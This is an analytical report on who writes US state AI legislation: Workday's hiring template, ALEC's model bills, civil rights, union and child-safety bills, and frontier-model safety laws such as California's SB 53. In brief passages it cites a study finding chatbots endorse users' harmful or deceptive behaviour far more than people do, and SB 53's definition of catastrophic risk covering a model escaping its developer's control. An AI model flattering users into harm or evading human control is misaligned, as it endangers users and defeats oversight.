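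Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Record that the clause was "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Employers are unlikely to volunteer that software controls their hiring, and the bills did not assign anyone outside the company to check. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, said that without audits it would be much harder to challenge a company that declared itself exempt.

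The template required impact assessments, which the company that makes or uses the tool can do itself, instead of audits, which at least in theory come from an impartial third party. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that neither the template nor the bills based on it let workers sue if AI harmed them.

Workday answered that the law should separate decisions that AI controls from those made by an informed person who uses its output, stays in control and is accountable for the result. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance with the California bill. The critics replied that such offices lack the staff, and often the expertise, to police AI in every workplace.

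Workday's distinction is reasonable, because a manager who reads every file and glances at a score is doing something different from one who approves a list in thirty seconds. But the clause doesn't separate these two managers well, since both can say that a human decided. A rule that defined meaningful review would serve Workday's stated purpose better. Colorado's 2026 law has such a standard for appeals.

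New York City offers some evidence that the critics' worry is realistic. *Regulating Robo-Bosses* (Scherer, 2024) uses the city's 2021 law on automated hiring tools as its main warning. Scherer argues that the law failed because its weak definitions, disclosure rules and enforcement let companies opt out in practice, and that the city's regulations narrowed the law's vague terms further. Legislators in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania still based bills on it, though they fixed some of its gaps.

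Scherer also thinks a weak law can be worse than none, because rules that require checks for only some kinds of discrimination imply that the others matter less. This argument is more speculative, since existing discrimination law would still apply and he doesn't show that courts or employers would read it more loosely.

Applicants can already sue over discrimination, as a case against Workday itself shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the company after more than 100 rejections for jobs he had applied for through its software. He alleges that the software is more likely to turn down applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Workday says the case has no merit. In July 2024 a federal court in California let discrimination claims against the company go ahead, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*. The template gave applicants no way to sue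 over a missing notice or a careless assessment, though a notice or a careful assessment might be how they discover the discrimination.

The Communications Workers of America, a labour union, was still criticising the template after the 2024 sessions. Its guide *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) lists "Workday Bills" as bad legislation to watch for.

### How ALEC adopts a model

Workday wrote one model bill in its own field, while the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) has a library of more than 1,000. Conservative activists founded ALEC in 1973 to bring state legislators and private companies together. It calls itself nonpartisan, but its more than 2,000 legislators, about a quarter of all state legislators, are largely Republican.

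*Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?*, a 2014 study by Hertel-Fernandez, explains how ALEC works. Legislators paid $50 a year to belong, while private members, including companies and trade associations, paid between $7,000 and $25,000. Both kinds of members sit on task forces, each covering its own subject. A task force discusses and votes on a draft, and the board of directors, made up of legislators, then approves or rejects it. ALEC publishes the approved text, which legislators can introduce in their own states.

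ALEC says that legislators make the final decision. But Hertel-Fernandez cites a *New York Times* report, based on meeting minutes, that corporate members sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators on a task force supported. Both accounts can be true, because the board can only approve drafts that reach it.

For example, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns against taxes and regulation, wrote the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act and published it in *Taxing Bias* (2025). The bill went to two task forces, one on tax and one on technology. Legislators and private members voted for it at ALEC's annual meeting in Indianapolis in July 2025, which more than 400 state lawmakers attended.

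The act would stop a state from taxing the computing power that AI systems use, or from taxing AI subscriptions more than other software. The template has only the phrase "as defined in state law" where other bills have a paragraph defining artificial intelligence, so it is easy to add to any state's code.

NCSL and the Council of State Governments do not draft model bills, but the National Council of Insurance Legislators does. MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (2025) reports that the insurance legislators' group began work in July 2025 on a model act that would require a qualified person, rather than an automated system, to make every decision to deny an insurance claim. The draft had to go through two more meetings before a committee vote.

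### What ALEC's AI models would do

ALEC had adopted seven model policies on AI by early 2026, the earliest dating from 2023. *State AI Policy Toolkit*, ALEC's guide for legislators, presents them as a package (Morabito, 2026). One is a resolution that supports free-market solutions and existing law, and two others would extend criminal laws to sexual deepfakes and AI-made images of child abuse.

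The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act followed in 2024. It would set up an office of AI policy that advises but does not regulate. The office would list the state's existing rules that affect AI, and agencies would list their own uses of it. The office would also run a "learning laboratory", a form of regulatory sandbox. Each agreement with a company would set how long the lighter rules last and how many users its product may have, according to R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*. Utah had already passed a law creating such a laboratory, and Morabito uses it as his example.

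ALEC approved three more models in July 2025, including the tax act. The Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act is ALEC's alternative to the Colorado approach. It affirms that discrimination is illegal whatever tool someone uses, adds no duty to check for it, and does not make developers liable for discrimination they neither intended nor knowingly helped.

The third, the Right to Compute Act, is the most ambitious. It declares that people have a fundamental right to own and use computing resources, including hardware, software and algorithms, for lawful purposes. Any government restriction must be "demonstrably necessary" and "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Courts call this strict scrutiny and normally reserve it for matters such as free speech. Most business regulation needs only a reasonable basis, and the challenger has to show that there isn't one, whereas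 the act would put the burden on the government.

The model bill also lists interests that count as compelling, such as fighting fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and controlling nuisances from data centres. These exceptions would let many AI laws survive. Rules that apply because of a system's size or power, before anyone has shown harm, would be less likely to survive.

In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, argue that the state should regulate harmful conduct and leave access to computing alone. They warn that a family could need official approval to run a powerful home server, and cite California's vetoed SB 1047 as a step in that direction. They concede that SB 1047 was meant to reach only the largest developers, so the threat to families is a prediction about later laws.

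Such an act might not restrain a legislature much, because a later legislature could generally pass a contrary law. It would limit agencies and local governments more strongly. But the model bill also includes a statement that the right is already part of the state constitution's protection of property. If a court accepted that, legislators would have to respect the right too.

### Where the models have gone

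Montana passed its Right to Compute Act, SB 212, in April 2025, three months before ALEC approved a model bill that Montana's text helped inspire. ALEC then offered its model to other states. Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the Montana bill, and Barkley and Chinault credit the work of the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank. The Montana law also requires a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls.

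| State | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 (2025) | Enacted |
| Idaho | S 1067 (2025) | Failed in committee |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6 (2025), a constitutional amendment | The House killed it |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 (2026) | Passed the House, and the Senate sent it to interim study |
| Ohio | HB 392 (2025–26) | Out of committee, but no House vote by August 2026 |
| South Carolina | H 4657 | Introduced |

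Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* also mentions a proposal in South Dakota. The headline overstates the spread of these laws. Bills were spreading, but only Montana had enacted one, and it was still the only state to have done so in April 2026.

New Hampshire's HB 1124 is the bill most clearly based on the ALEC model. Its author, Republican representative Keith Ammon, kept the claim that existing constitutional rights "also embody" a right to own and use technological tools, and added free expression and privacy to the property rights that ALEC's text relies on. According to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop*, Ammon's own argument compared combinations of logic gates, the basic components of computers, to combinations of letters, which the government can't restrict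 without a very strong reason.

The House committee backed the bill 15 to 0. On 11 March 2026 the House passed it by voice vote on the consent calendar, a list of bills expected to cause no dispute. The same week, members voted down a one-year ban on new data centres. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, had testified in favour of the bill, and ALEC's lobbying arm wrote to senators in April to support it. *HB1124* (2026), a page on the website of the New Hampshire advocacy group Cornerstone, records 96 public submissions against the bill and 11 for it. In May the Senate sent it to interim study, which ended its chances that year.

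State think tanks often promote the bills locally. The Buckeye Institute testified for Ohio's bill, and the Palmetto Promise Institute promoted South Carolina's. The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, a national conservative campaign group, recommends the tax act and points readers to the Idaho bill. Legislators may therefore hear the same idea from several organisations, which can make it look more widely supported than it is.

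The other models are harder to trace. Morabito names no state that has adopted the tax act. He cites instead a 2023 New York bill, which ALEC opposes, that would have imposed a surcharge on companies that replaced workers with machines or AI. Texas has a sandbox like Utah's, and Delaware's Democratic governor signed a resolution in July 2025 to draft one, but both states could have taken the idea from Utah rather than ALEC. Nearly every state now has a law against sexual deepfakes, but some of these laws, such as Virginia's from 2019, are older than ALEC's models.

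Colorado considered SB25B-008, a bill like the anti-discrimination model, in its August 2025 special session but did not pass it. The 2026 compromise came closer to what ALEC had wanted, but it kept duties to notify people and explain decisions, which ALEC's model does not include.

Bills that resemble ALEC's models can easily be mistaken for bills ALEC influenced, as in Arizona. AZ AI Agenda, a newsletter on AI in the state, reported in 2026 that legislators were echoing ALEC's toolkit. One of its examples, HB 2592, would push state agencies to use AI and identify rules that block innovation. An Arizona senator also sits on ALEC's board. But the newsletter also counted bills on nursing pilots and AI-assisted divorce arbitration as aligned with ALEC, and those have no counterpart among the seven model bills.

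### Which legislators use ALEC's bills

Hertel-Fernandez studied why some legislators rely on business's model bills and others don't. He combined a 1995 survey of legislators with a leaked ALEC scorecard from the same year, which listed 231 enactments of ALEC's model bills in 49 states. Virginia had the most, with 21, and Montana was fifth, with 10.

States enacted more ALEC bills where legislators were more conservative, had fewer resources and spent less of their time on policy. His model predicted 14 enactments in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. The median state enacted three. Resources made a large difference in conservative states but no clear difference in liberal ones.

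He found the same among individual legislators. Of 1,236 legislators in ten states, 53% had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill. Those with no committee leadership post took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, against 7% for those with three or more posts. Among the most conservative legislators, the share fell from 35% to 10%. Committee leaders usually have more staff and know their subject better. Ideology mattered more than party, and about 36% of non-Republicans had also introduced or sponsored an ALEC bill.

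His explanation is that writing a bill takes ideas, research, legal drafting and expert witnesses, which ALEC supplies cheaply to legislators who already like its aims. An Oregon representative told an interviewer in 2012 that ALEC was "a great resource" because his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week. A Virginia Democrat thought some of his progressive colleagues had sponsored ALEC bills without hearing how they would affect workers.

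Hertel-Fernandez discusses most of the study's limits. The statistics show only correlation, and the main data cover one year and come from ALEC's own list. He checked that list against actual laws in ten states, and nearly all the entries matched. The states that scored high in 1995 also tended to score high in 2009. But legislators in 1995 had no easy way to look up another state's bill, and now they can find dozens in minutes, so ALEC may matter less as a source of text than it did then.

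Montana's Right to Compute Act fits his account of part-time, conservative legislatures, but in that case ALEC followed Montana. New Hampshire fits better, since a bill passed the House there without a debate even though most public submissions were against it. Workday's campaign doesn't fit, because its template did well in California and New York, which have some of the best-staffed legislatures in the country, and with Democrats who wanted to regulate AI. Staff lawyers can draft a bill, but in 2023 few of them knew how hiring software worked, while Workday did and had a text ready.

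### Why companies write rules for themselves

Many companies oppose AI bills, but Workday wrote one and says it did so because it wants the same rules everywhere. Morse told Maryland lawmakers that states needed a common model so that regulation "doesn't collapse under its own weight", and Shavers gave a similar reason for working with legislators elsewhere. Uniform rules would spare companies the patchwork of differing state rules that the industry complains about.

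But uniformity explains only why a company would want a template, since strict laws can be as uniform as weak ones. It doesn't explain why the template covered only tools that control a decision, let companies assess themselves and left enforcement to public officials. Those choices reduce what Workday and its customers would have to do and how often anyone could take them to court. Workday may sincerely believe they also make good policy, and the text alone can't settle its motive.

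The third reason is to act before someone else writes a stricter bill. The Record reports that technology companies had already done this with privacy, where Amazon helped write legislation that became a model for several states. Once a few states have passed a bill, legislators elsewhere can present it as moderate and tested, and anyone who wants stricter rules has to argue for departing from it.

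The R Street Institute, a free-market group, openly promoted the ALEC model as a "welcome alternative" to the laws of California and Colorado, writing that state policymakers would keep wanting to "do something" about AI. Creating an office to study AI lets legislators say that the state has acted, while imposing few new duties on companies.

ALEC has since applied the same approach to newer worries. It says it approved 74 models at its July 2026 meeting, including an act on AI and mental health, an area where some states had already restricted chatbots. The act would require companies to be open about their use of AI, set a standard for liability and protect personal data. It would also give a voluntary safe harbour to developers who follow responsible practices. Another model sets out principles on data centres that reject outright bans but would make the centres pay for the extra load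 they put on the electricity grid.

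## Bills from civil rights, labour, consumer and child-safety groups

Workday's template let companies check their own software and gave rejected applicants no right to sue. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a legal organisation that works against racial discrimination, published its model *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023) in December 2023, a few weeks before the first bills resembling Workday's template appeared. The committee's model would instead require independent audits and let individuals sue companies. The NAACP and the National Urban League endorsed it.

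### A civil rights model addressed to Congress

The act would ban algorithms that discriminate, including those with a disparate impact, meaning they disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Texas's 2025 AI law also bans discrimination, but Hayden notes that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent under that law.

Companies would have to check for bias in four steps:

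1. The company does a short evaluation of whether its algorithm could plausibly cause harm.
2. If harm is plausible, it hires an independent auditor, who studies how the algorithm works, how it might discriminate and how to prevent that.
3. Once the algorithm is in use, the company using it assesses it every year, and the developer reviews the results.
4. Both companies report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, and post summaries on their websites.

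The first step is the weak point, because a company that finds no plausible harm never has to hire an auditor. Critics had the same worry about Workday's "controlling factor" clause. But wrongly finding no plausible harm is riskier under the civil rights model, because the FTC, state officials and the people affected could all sue.

Under the Online Civil Rights Act, Ben, the applicant whose file no manager opened, would get a short notice that the employer was using an algorithm. He could probably ask for an explanation, and he could sue if he suspected bias.

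Businesses object to bills like this because discrimination is already illegal, with or without software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar point against Colorado's law. The Lawyers' Committee answers that algorithms can do harm without anyone detecting it, and that audits create a paper trail for enforcement. That is a good answer in Ben's case, because he can't complain about bias he can't see. It doesn't justify everything else in the model bill, such as the rule that companies need a person's express consent before training an algorithm on their data. A legislator who wanted only a hiring bill would have had to cut most of the text.

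The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote its model bill for Congress, which is probably why no state bill seems to have come from it. The committee's president, Damon Hewitt, said legislators could adopt it in whole or in part, according to TheHub.news' *Lawyers Committee Debuts New Legislation Protecting Civil Rights in the Usage*. But a state can't give orders to the FTC, so a state legislator would have had to rewrite the enforcement sections first, whereas Workday's draft was ready for a state code.

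The Lawyers' Committee also took text from several earlier proposals, including AB 331, the forerunner of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930. Workday may have borrowed from the same bill, so its lenient template and the Committee's strict one could have a common source.

### What unions ask for

The Communications Workers of America's guide, *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, lists criteria for judging bills but contains no bill text. CWA based its principles on a presentation by the Center for Democracy & Technology, the digital rights group whose staff had criticised the Workday bills.

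The union wants rules for any system that makes or helps to make employment decisions, which is much broader than Workday's "controlling factor". Employers would have to disclose the system, test it for bias and share the audit results. Workers could ask for a human to review any decision, and unions could examine the software themselves. Employers could not use the system to identify or punish union organisers. The union's main demand on monitoring software is that employers collect only the data they need.

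Legislators can get model bills from labour and consumer groups. According to CWA, a committee of AFL-CIO affiliates has a menu of model legislation, and the UC Berkeley Labor Center was developing another. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, was working on a stronger version of Colorado's 2024 law to introduce in friendly states. Colorado has since replaced that law with a weaker one.

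CWA recommends the 2024 Colorado law but also lists Colorado among at least 11 states with "Workday Bills". The Record had found such bills in six states. The overlap may be because the Colorado law descends from the Connecticut bill, and a union could reasonably like the law whatever its origins.

The union's favoured bills have not done well outside California. Massachusetts included its bill on workers' data and automated decisions in a study. CWA reports that a New York committee "gutted" the BOT Act, which more than two dozen unions and advocacy groups supported.

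### The second No Robo Bosses bill

California has gone furthest on AI at work. In 2025 its legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters co-sponsored it, according to *SB 7*, a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The version the committee considered would have let affected workers or their representatives enforce the law themselves.

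Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 that October. He agreed that automated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even harmless tools. He also opposed the ban on using customer ratings as the main input, since an employer might want to reward highly rated staff.

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) compares it with the vetoed bill. He dropped the ban on relying on customer ratings and the duty to notify workers before using an automated system. Employers would not have to tell job applicants about the system either. He kept the rule that no employer may discipline or fire a worker based solely on such a system's output. Under the June version, an employer who relied mainly on the output needed a human reviewer to investigate independently, and could not use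 the output if the reviewer did not corroborate it.

Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the final text requires a human to corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, which sounds less demanding than an independent investigation. Still, no other state bans decisions based solely on software in this way, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The law also forbids employers to use automated systems to predict that a worker will exercise legal rights and then act against that worker. This comes close to CWA's demand about organisers. The committee's staff found a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups of employees likely to organise.

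The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. It argued that SB 947 covered businesses of every size and even low-risk tools, and that a small mistake could land an employer in court. It also warned that the bill would discourage development of software that helps reduce bias. McNerney replied that employers could keep using such systems as long as a human was involved in important decisions. The bill's supporters cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé site, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers and a fifth of those let it decide alone.

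That would be 12% of all managers, though a résumé site's survey is weak evidence for such an important figure. If the figure is about right, most employers would have to change little, which also weakens the Chamber's warning about costs. The Chamber's objection to the bill's scope was stronger, because the June version also banned predicting workers' behaviour for any employment decision, which has nothing to do with whether a human approves a dismissal.

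The changes that won Newsom's signature hurt job applicants the most. Unions represent people who already have jobs, and the union bill that became law does not require employers to tell applicants anything. SB 947 also lets a union waive the bill's rules in a collective agreement if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in another way, which gives unions something to bargain with.

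SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that unions wanted Newsom, who is expected to run for president in 2028, to sign. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that labour leaders told Newsom his decisions would affect their support. Newsom signed seven and vetoed two, both meant to protect health care workers. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanence, told Johnson that software scoring her empathy had trouble with her hoarse voice. She called the new laws a big win but was unhappy about the vetoes.

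Other laws in the package restrict software that reads workers' emotions, ban surveillance in workplace bathrooms and require employers to report when AI has caused a mass layoff. Earlier that September, CWA had its own success with AB 1609. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), CWA sponsored the bill, which requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. A 2024 California bill would have protected the core work of call-centre staff. AB 1609 instead gives customers a right to human service, which has much the same effect on jobs.

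### Chatbots: a vetoed bill, a ballot measure and a law

Children's groups have had more success with audits and lawsuits than civil rights groups have. In 2025 California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, sponsored the stricter one, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, and supported the other, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243.

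AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversation. Newsom vetoed it, writing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He signed SB 243, which requires notices, break reminders and crisis referrals, and lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

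In early 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. If voters had approved it, it would have become law without going through the legislature. A coalition of child-safety, civil society and technology policy groups objected to the text and the process. The advocacy group Children Now said the measure was full of loopholes and would have been hard to enforce. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then put it on hold.

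According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), Padilla's new bill and a parallel one by Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan both sought to build on the measure's framework of age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy rules and audits. SB 1119 had no outside sponsor, so the official sponsorship record lists neither Common Sense Media nor OpenAI. Their influence is visible only in the history of the framework, which doesn't show how much of the measure's wording carried over.

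The framework also drew on a December 2025 letter in which 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies for independent audits and child-safety assessments, among other things. Its definition of "excessively sycophantic" replies (those that flatter a child so much that they undermine the child's judgement) reuses language from California's privacy law. To support this clause, staff cited a 2026 study in *Science*, which found that chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did.

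SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its supporters call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents had sued OpenAI. Chatbot operators must assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits, duties that no other state imposes on them, according to Tobey and colleagues. In the June version, a child could talk to a chatbot for at most two hours a day unless a parent changed the setting. Operators would have to notify parents with linked accounts within 12 hours if their child seemed to be at serious risk. Prosecutors could seek up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation, and children who suffered actual harm could sue.

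The California Chamber and other trade groups called these duties too prescriptive. TechNet, a technology lobby, complained that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243, the earlier law it builds on. The American Innovators Network warned about the cost to startups. Supporters could respond that companies had already adopted several of the safeguards under pressure from lawsuits. OpenAI had added parental controls and alerts for teenagers in distress, and Character.AI had announced a ban on users under 18. This answers the cost objection better for large companies than for a startup that has to pay for an annual audit.

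Companies may also argue that the law restricts free speech, as Character.AI did in the lawsuit over the Florida boy's death. The judge rejected that defence and let the case go ahead, but it has since settled. The committee's staff think a state may restrict what an AI produces on its own, though they admit courts are only starting to deal with the question. Their analysis is useful but not neutral, because Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee and co-wrote the parallel bill.

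Some child-safety advocates thought SB 1119 was too weak. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) listed the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego among the opponents, along with the technology lobbies. By July the institute had offered to support the bill if Padilla added elements of New York's S 9051. That bill, which New York's legislature passed, builds on the text of AB 1064, Common Sense Media's failed California bill.

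The origin of New York's 2025 companion chatbot law is harder to trace. Legislators passed it as part of a large budget bill, S 3008, and New York has no formal role for outside sponsors, so the bill's record does not identify a group behind it.

### Allies on the left and right

SB 1119 drew an unusually varied group of supporters for an AI bill, including Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Los Angeles school district, the California Catholic Conference and Transparency Coalition.AI, which campaigns for AI transparency laws.

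Conservative family-policy groups make a similar case nationally. In his memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden defends state chatbot laws as commonsense protection, cites the same teenagers' deaths as the California committee, and blames technology lobbyists for seeking the broadest possible federal override of state law. The memo surveys existing laws and offers no draft bill, so it mainly gives Republican legislators a conservative argument for voting yes.

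The alliance works partly because one bill can include what each side wants. Republican-backed chatbot bills tend to have strong age checks and parental controls, while civil rights and consumer groups have long asked for audits and a right to sue. SB 1119 has all four. Its age checks rely on a 2025 California law that lets parents set an age range on a child's device, which the device will pass on to apps from 2027. Hayden had noted that the 2025 chatbot laws in California and New Hampshire lacked age verification, so the new law also fills a gap conservatives had pointed out.

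The agreement on protecting children has not extended to protecting workers. SB 947 passed the Senate 29 to 9, and the hiring laws that civil rights groups wanted have mostly failed or been narrowed. One reason may be that parents of either party can picture how a chatbot might harm a child, while people affected by bias in a ranking system can't see it.

### Doctors, therapists and performers

Some of the most successful AI bills protect a particular line of work. Doctors, for example, have an interest in limiting how health insurers use software to refuse treatment. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, which allows only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Maryland's HB 820, passed in 2025, prohibits using an AI recommendation as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care.

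Either law lets an insurer keep using its software if a qualified person makes the final decision. That makes the rules easy for insurers to accept, but as with hiring software, the protection depends on what counts as a real review.

Illinois went further for therapists with HB 1806 of 2025. It reserves therapy for licensed professionals and bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or talking to clients as a therapist. Therapists may use AI to transcribe sessions only if they tell the client and get consent. In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 903, which has the same title. It would ban psychotherapy by companion chatbot and require a professional to approve AI's use in triage, therapeutic decisions and detecting mental states. Many of these provisions also appear in the Illinois law, so California's drafters probably consulted it.

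Unlike Illinois, Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots. Its 2025 law requires them to disclose that the bot isn't human and to label advertisements, and bars them from selling identifiable user data. Hayden cites a survey in which more than a third of American adults said they used chatbots every week for mental health issues. The survey comes from a company that runs a clinic, so the figure may be too high, but some of those people can't afford a therapist. The Illinois rule protects them from bad advice but also removes an option, while Utah's leaves them to judge the advice for themselves. Therapists gain from the Illinois rule whether or not it is better for patients, so their support is weak evidence that it is.

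Performers have won rules on digital copies of their voices and likenesses. Tennessee law already protected a person's name, photograph and likeness, and the state's ELVIS Act of 2024 added the voice. Record companies and musicians' groups campaigned for the act in Tennessee, whose capital is the centre of country music. New York voids a digital replica contract if it lacks a reasonably specific description of how the replica will be used, and separate rules require written consent before anyone makes a digital copy of a fashion model.

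Actors also worry about AI-generated characters that don't copy any particular person. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, co-sponsored bills in the 2026 California labour package. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Newsom also signed a law that September requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. New York had passed a similar law a year earlier, but unlike California's, it does not cover audio-only advertisements. A company that uses the same advertisement in both states therefore has two disclosure rules to follow.

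### Why organised professions do better

Bills that protect a profession have a built-in advantage because states already license doctors, nurses and therapists. A bill can extend an existing rule to software, and the existing licensing board can enforce it. Tennessee similarly added one word, "voice", to a right it already recognised. The Online Civil Rights Act, by contrast, would have needed auditors, reports and a new duty of care.

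The people who benefit are also easy to mobilise. A nurses' union has staff, money and members in most legislative districts, and its members know what they stand to lose. The costs fall on a few companies, or are spread so thinly among patients and customers that hardly anyone notices them. Job applicants are harder to mobilise. They far outnumber nurses, but they have no organisation, and most stop being applicants within months.

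Narrow bills also attract less opposition. SB 947 covers nearly every employer in California, public and private, and about 50 organisations registered against it, including Uber, winegrape growers, credit unions and county governments. AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored, applies only to clinical work, so employers such as grape growers have no reason to oppose it. The bill bars health care providers from using AI to perform tasks that require a licence and protects the professional's independent judgement.

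Some labour bills apply where the state is the employer, so no private company has to change anything. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 928, which stops California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be people. The unions representing the teachers sponsored both bills.

Legislators can also present these bills as measures for patient safety or good teaching, which sounds better than protecting jobs and is often accurate. A nurse who has to follow a program's wrong advice endangers the patient. The argument is weaker for AB 2148, because its rule that every contractor must be a person applies even where software would do the work well.

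Most of these examples are bills that passed, so they don't show how often such bills fail. In California, Newsom vetoed several union bills on AI in 2025, and the two he rejected from the 2026 package were for health care workers, whose unions are among the best organised in the state. Johnson quotes Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state labour federation, as saying that unions still had work to do, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare".

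## AI safety groups and bills on frontier models

Small non-profits do much of the work on bills to prevent catastrophic AI accidents. These laws would protect everyone a little, so no occupation has a special reason to campaign for them, as nurses and teachers do for their own bills through their unions. Two of the non-profits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, have worked on frontier-model bills in at least six states. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020 and still leads it. The Secure AI Project helps legislators write policies against severe harm from advanced AI.

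### California's two attempts

In 2024 Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action were the outside sponsors of California's SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's bill went much further than later laws. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down and submit to third-party audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on evidence and could change with the technology.

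Newsom then convened a group of experts under Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their report, published in June 2025, described growing evidence of risks such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. It recommended that developers disclose how they manage these risks and report serious incidents, and that the state strengthen protection for whistleblowers. The experts did not endorse a specific bill, but a month later Wiener rewrote his new one, SB 53, around their findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, this time with the Secure AI Project.

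The report probably helped Wiener a good deal, because Newsom would have found it awkward to veto what his own experts had recommended. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025),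 an archived copy of the law, a large developer must:

- publish a safety framework on ten topics, such as how it tests for dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft, and then follow it
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model
- send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
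- let safety staff report dangers to the authorities without retaliation, and give them an anonymous channel inside the company

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

SB 53 leaves the content of the framework to the company. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, for example, but the law doesn't require an audit. This gives companies a reason to be vague, since one that promises specific tests can be penalized for not running them. Supporters can answer that publication lets outsiders compare the frameworks and shame the companies whose frameworks say the least. The incident rule also has a gap. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death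 or injury.

New York made a similar retreat within a single bill, the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Encode lists the act among its wins. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, had already found in July that the year's three main frontier bills had converged on transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

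### What Nebraska and Utah borrowed

Two Republican state legislators introduced bills on frontier models in January 2026. Tanya Storer introduced LB 1083 in Nebraska on January 15, with Carolyn Bosn as co-introducer. Doug Fiefia, a former Google executive, introduced HB 286 in Utah on January 19.

California's SB 53 has a 31-word clause on the thresholds a developer uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) and the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) both repeat 29 of those words in the same order and change only the endings of the other two, from "defining and assessing" to "defines and assesses". The safety plan in Utah's bill also covers California's ten topics in the same order, and Nebraska's covers them in two groups.

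The changes are more interesting than the copying, because most of them made the bills stricter than California's law.

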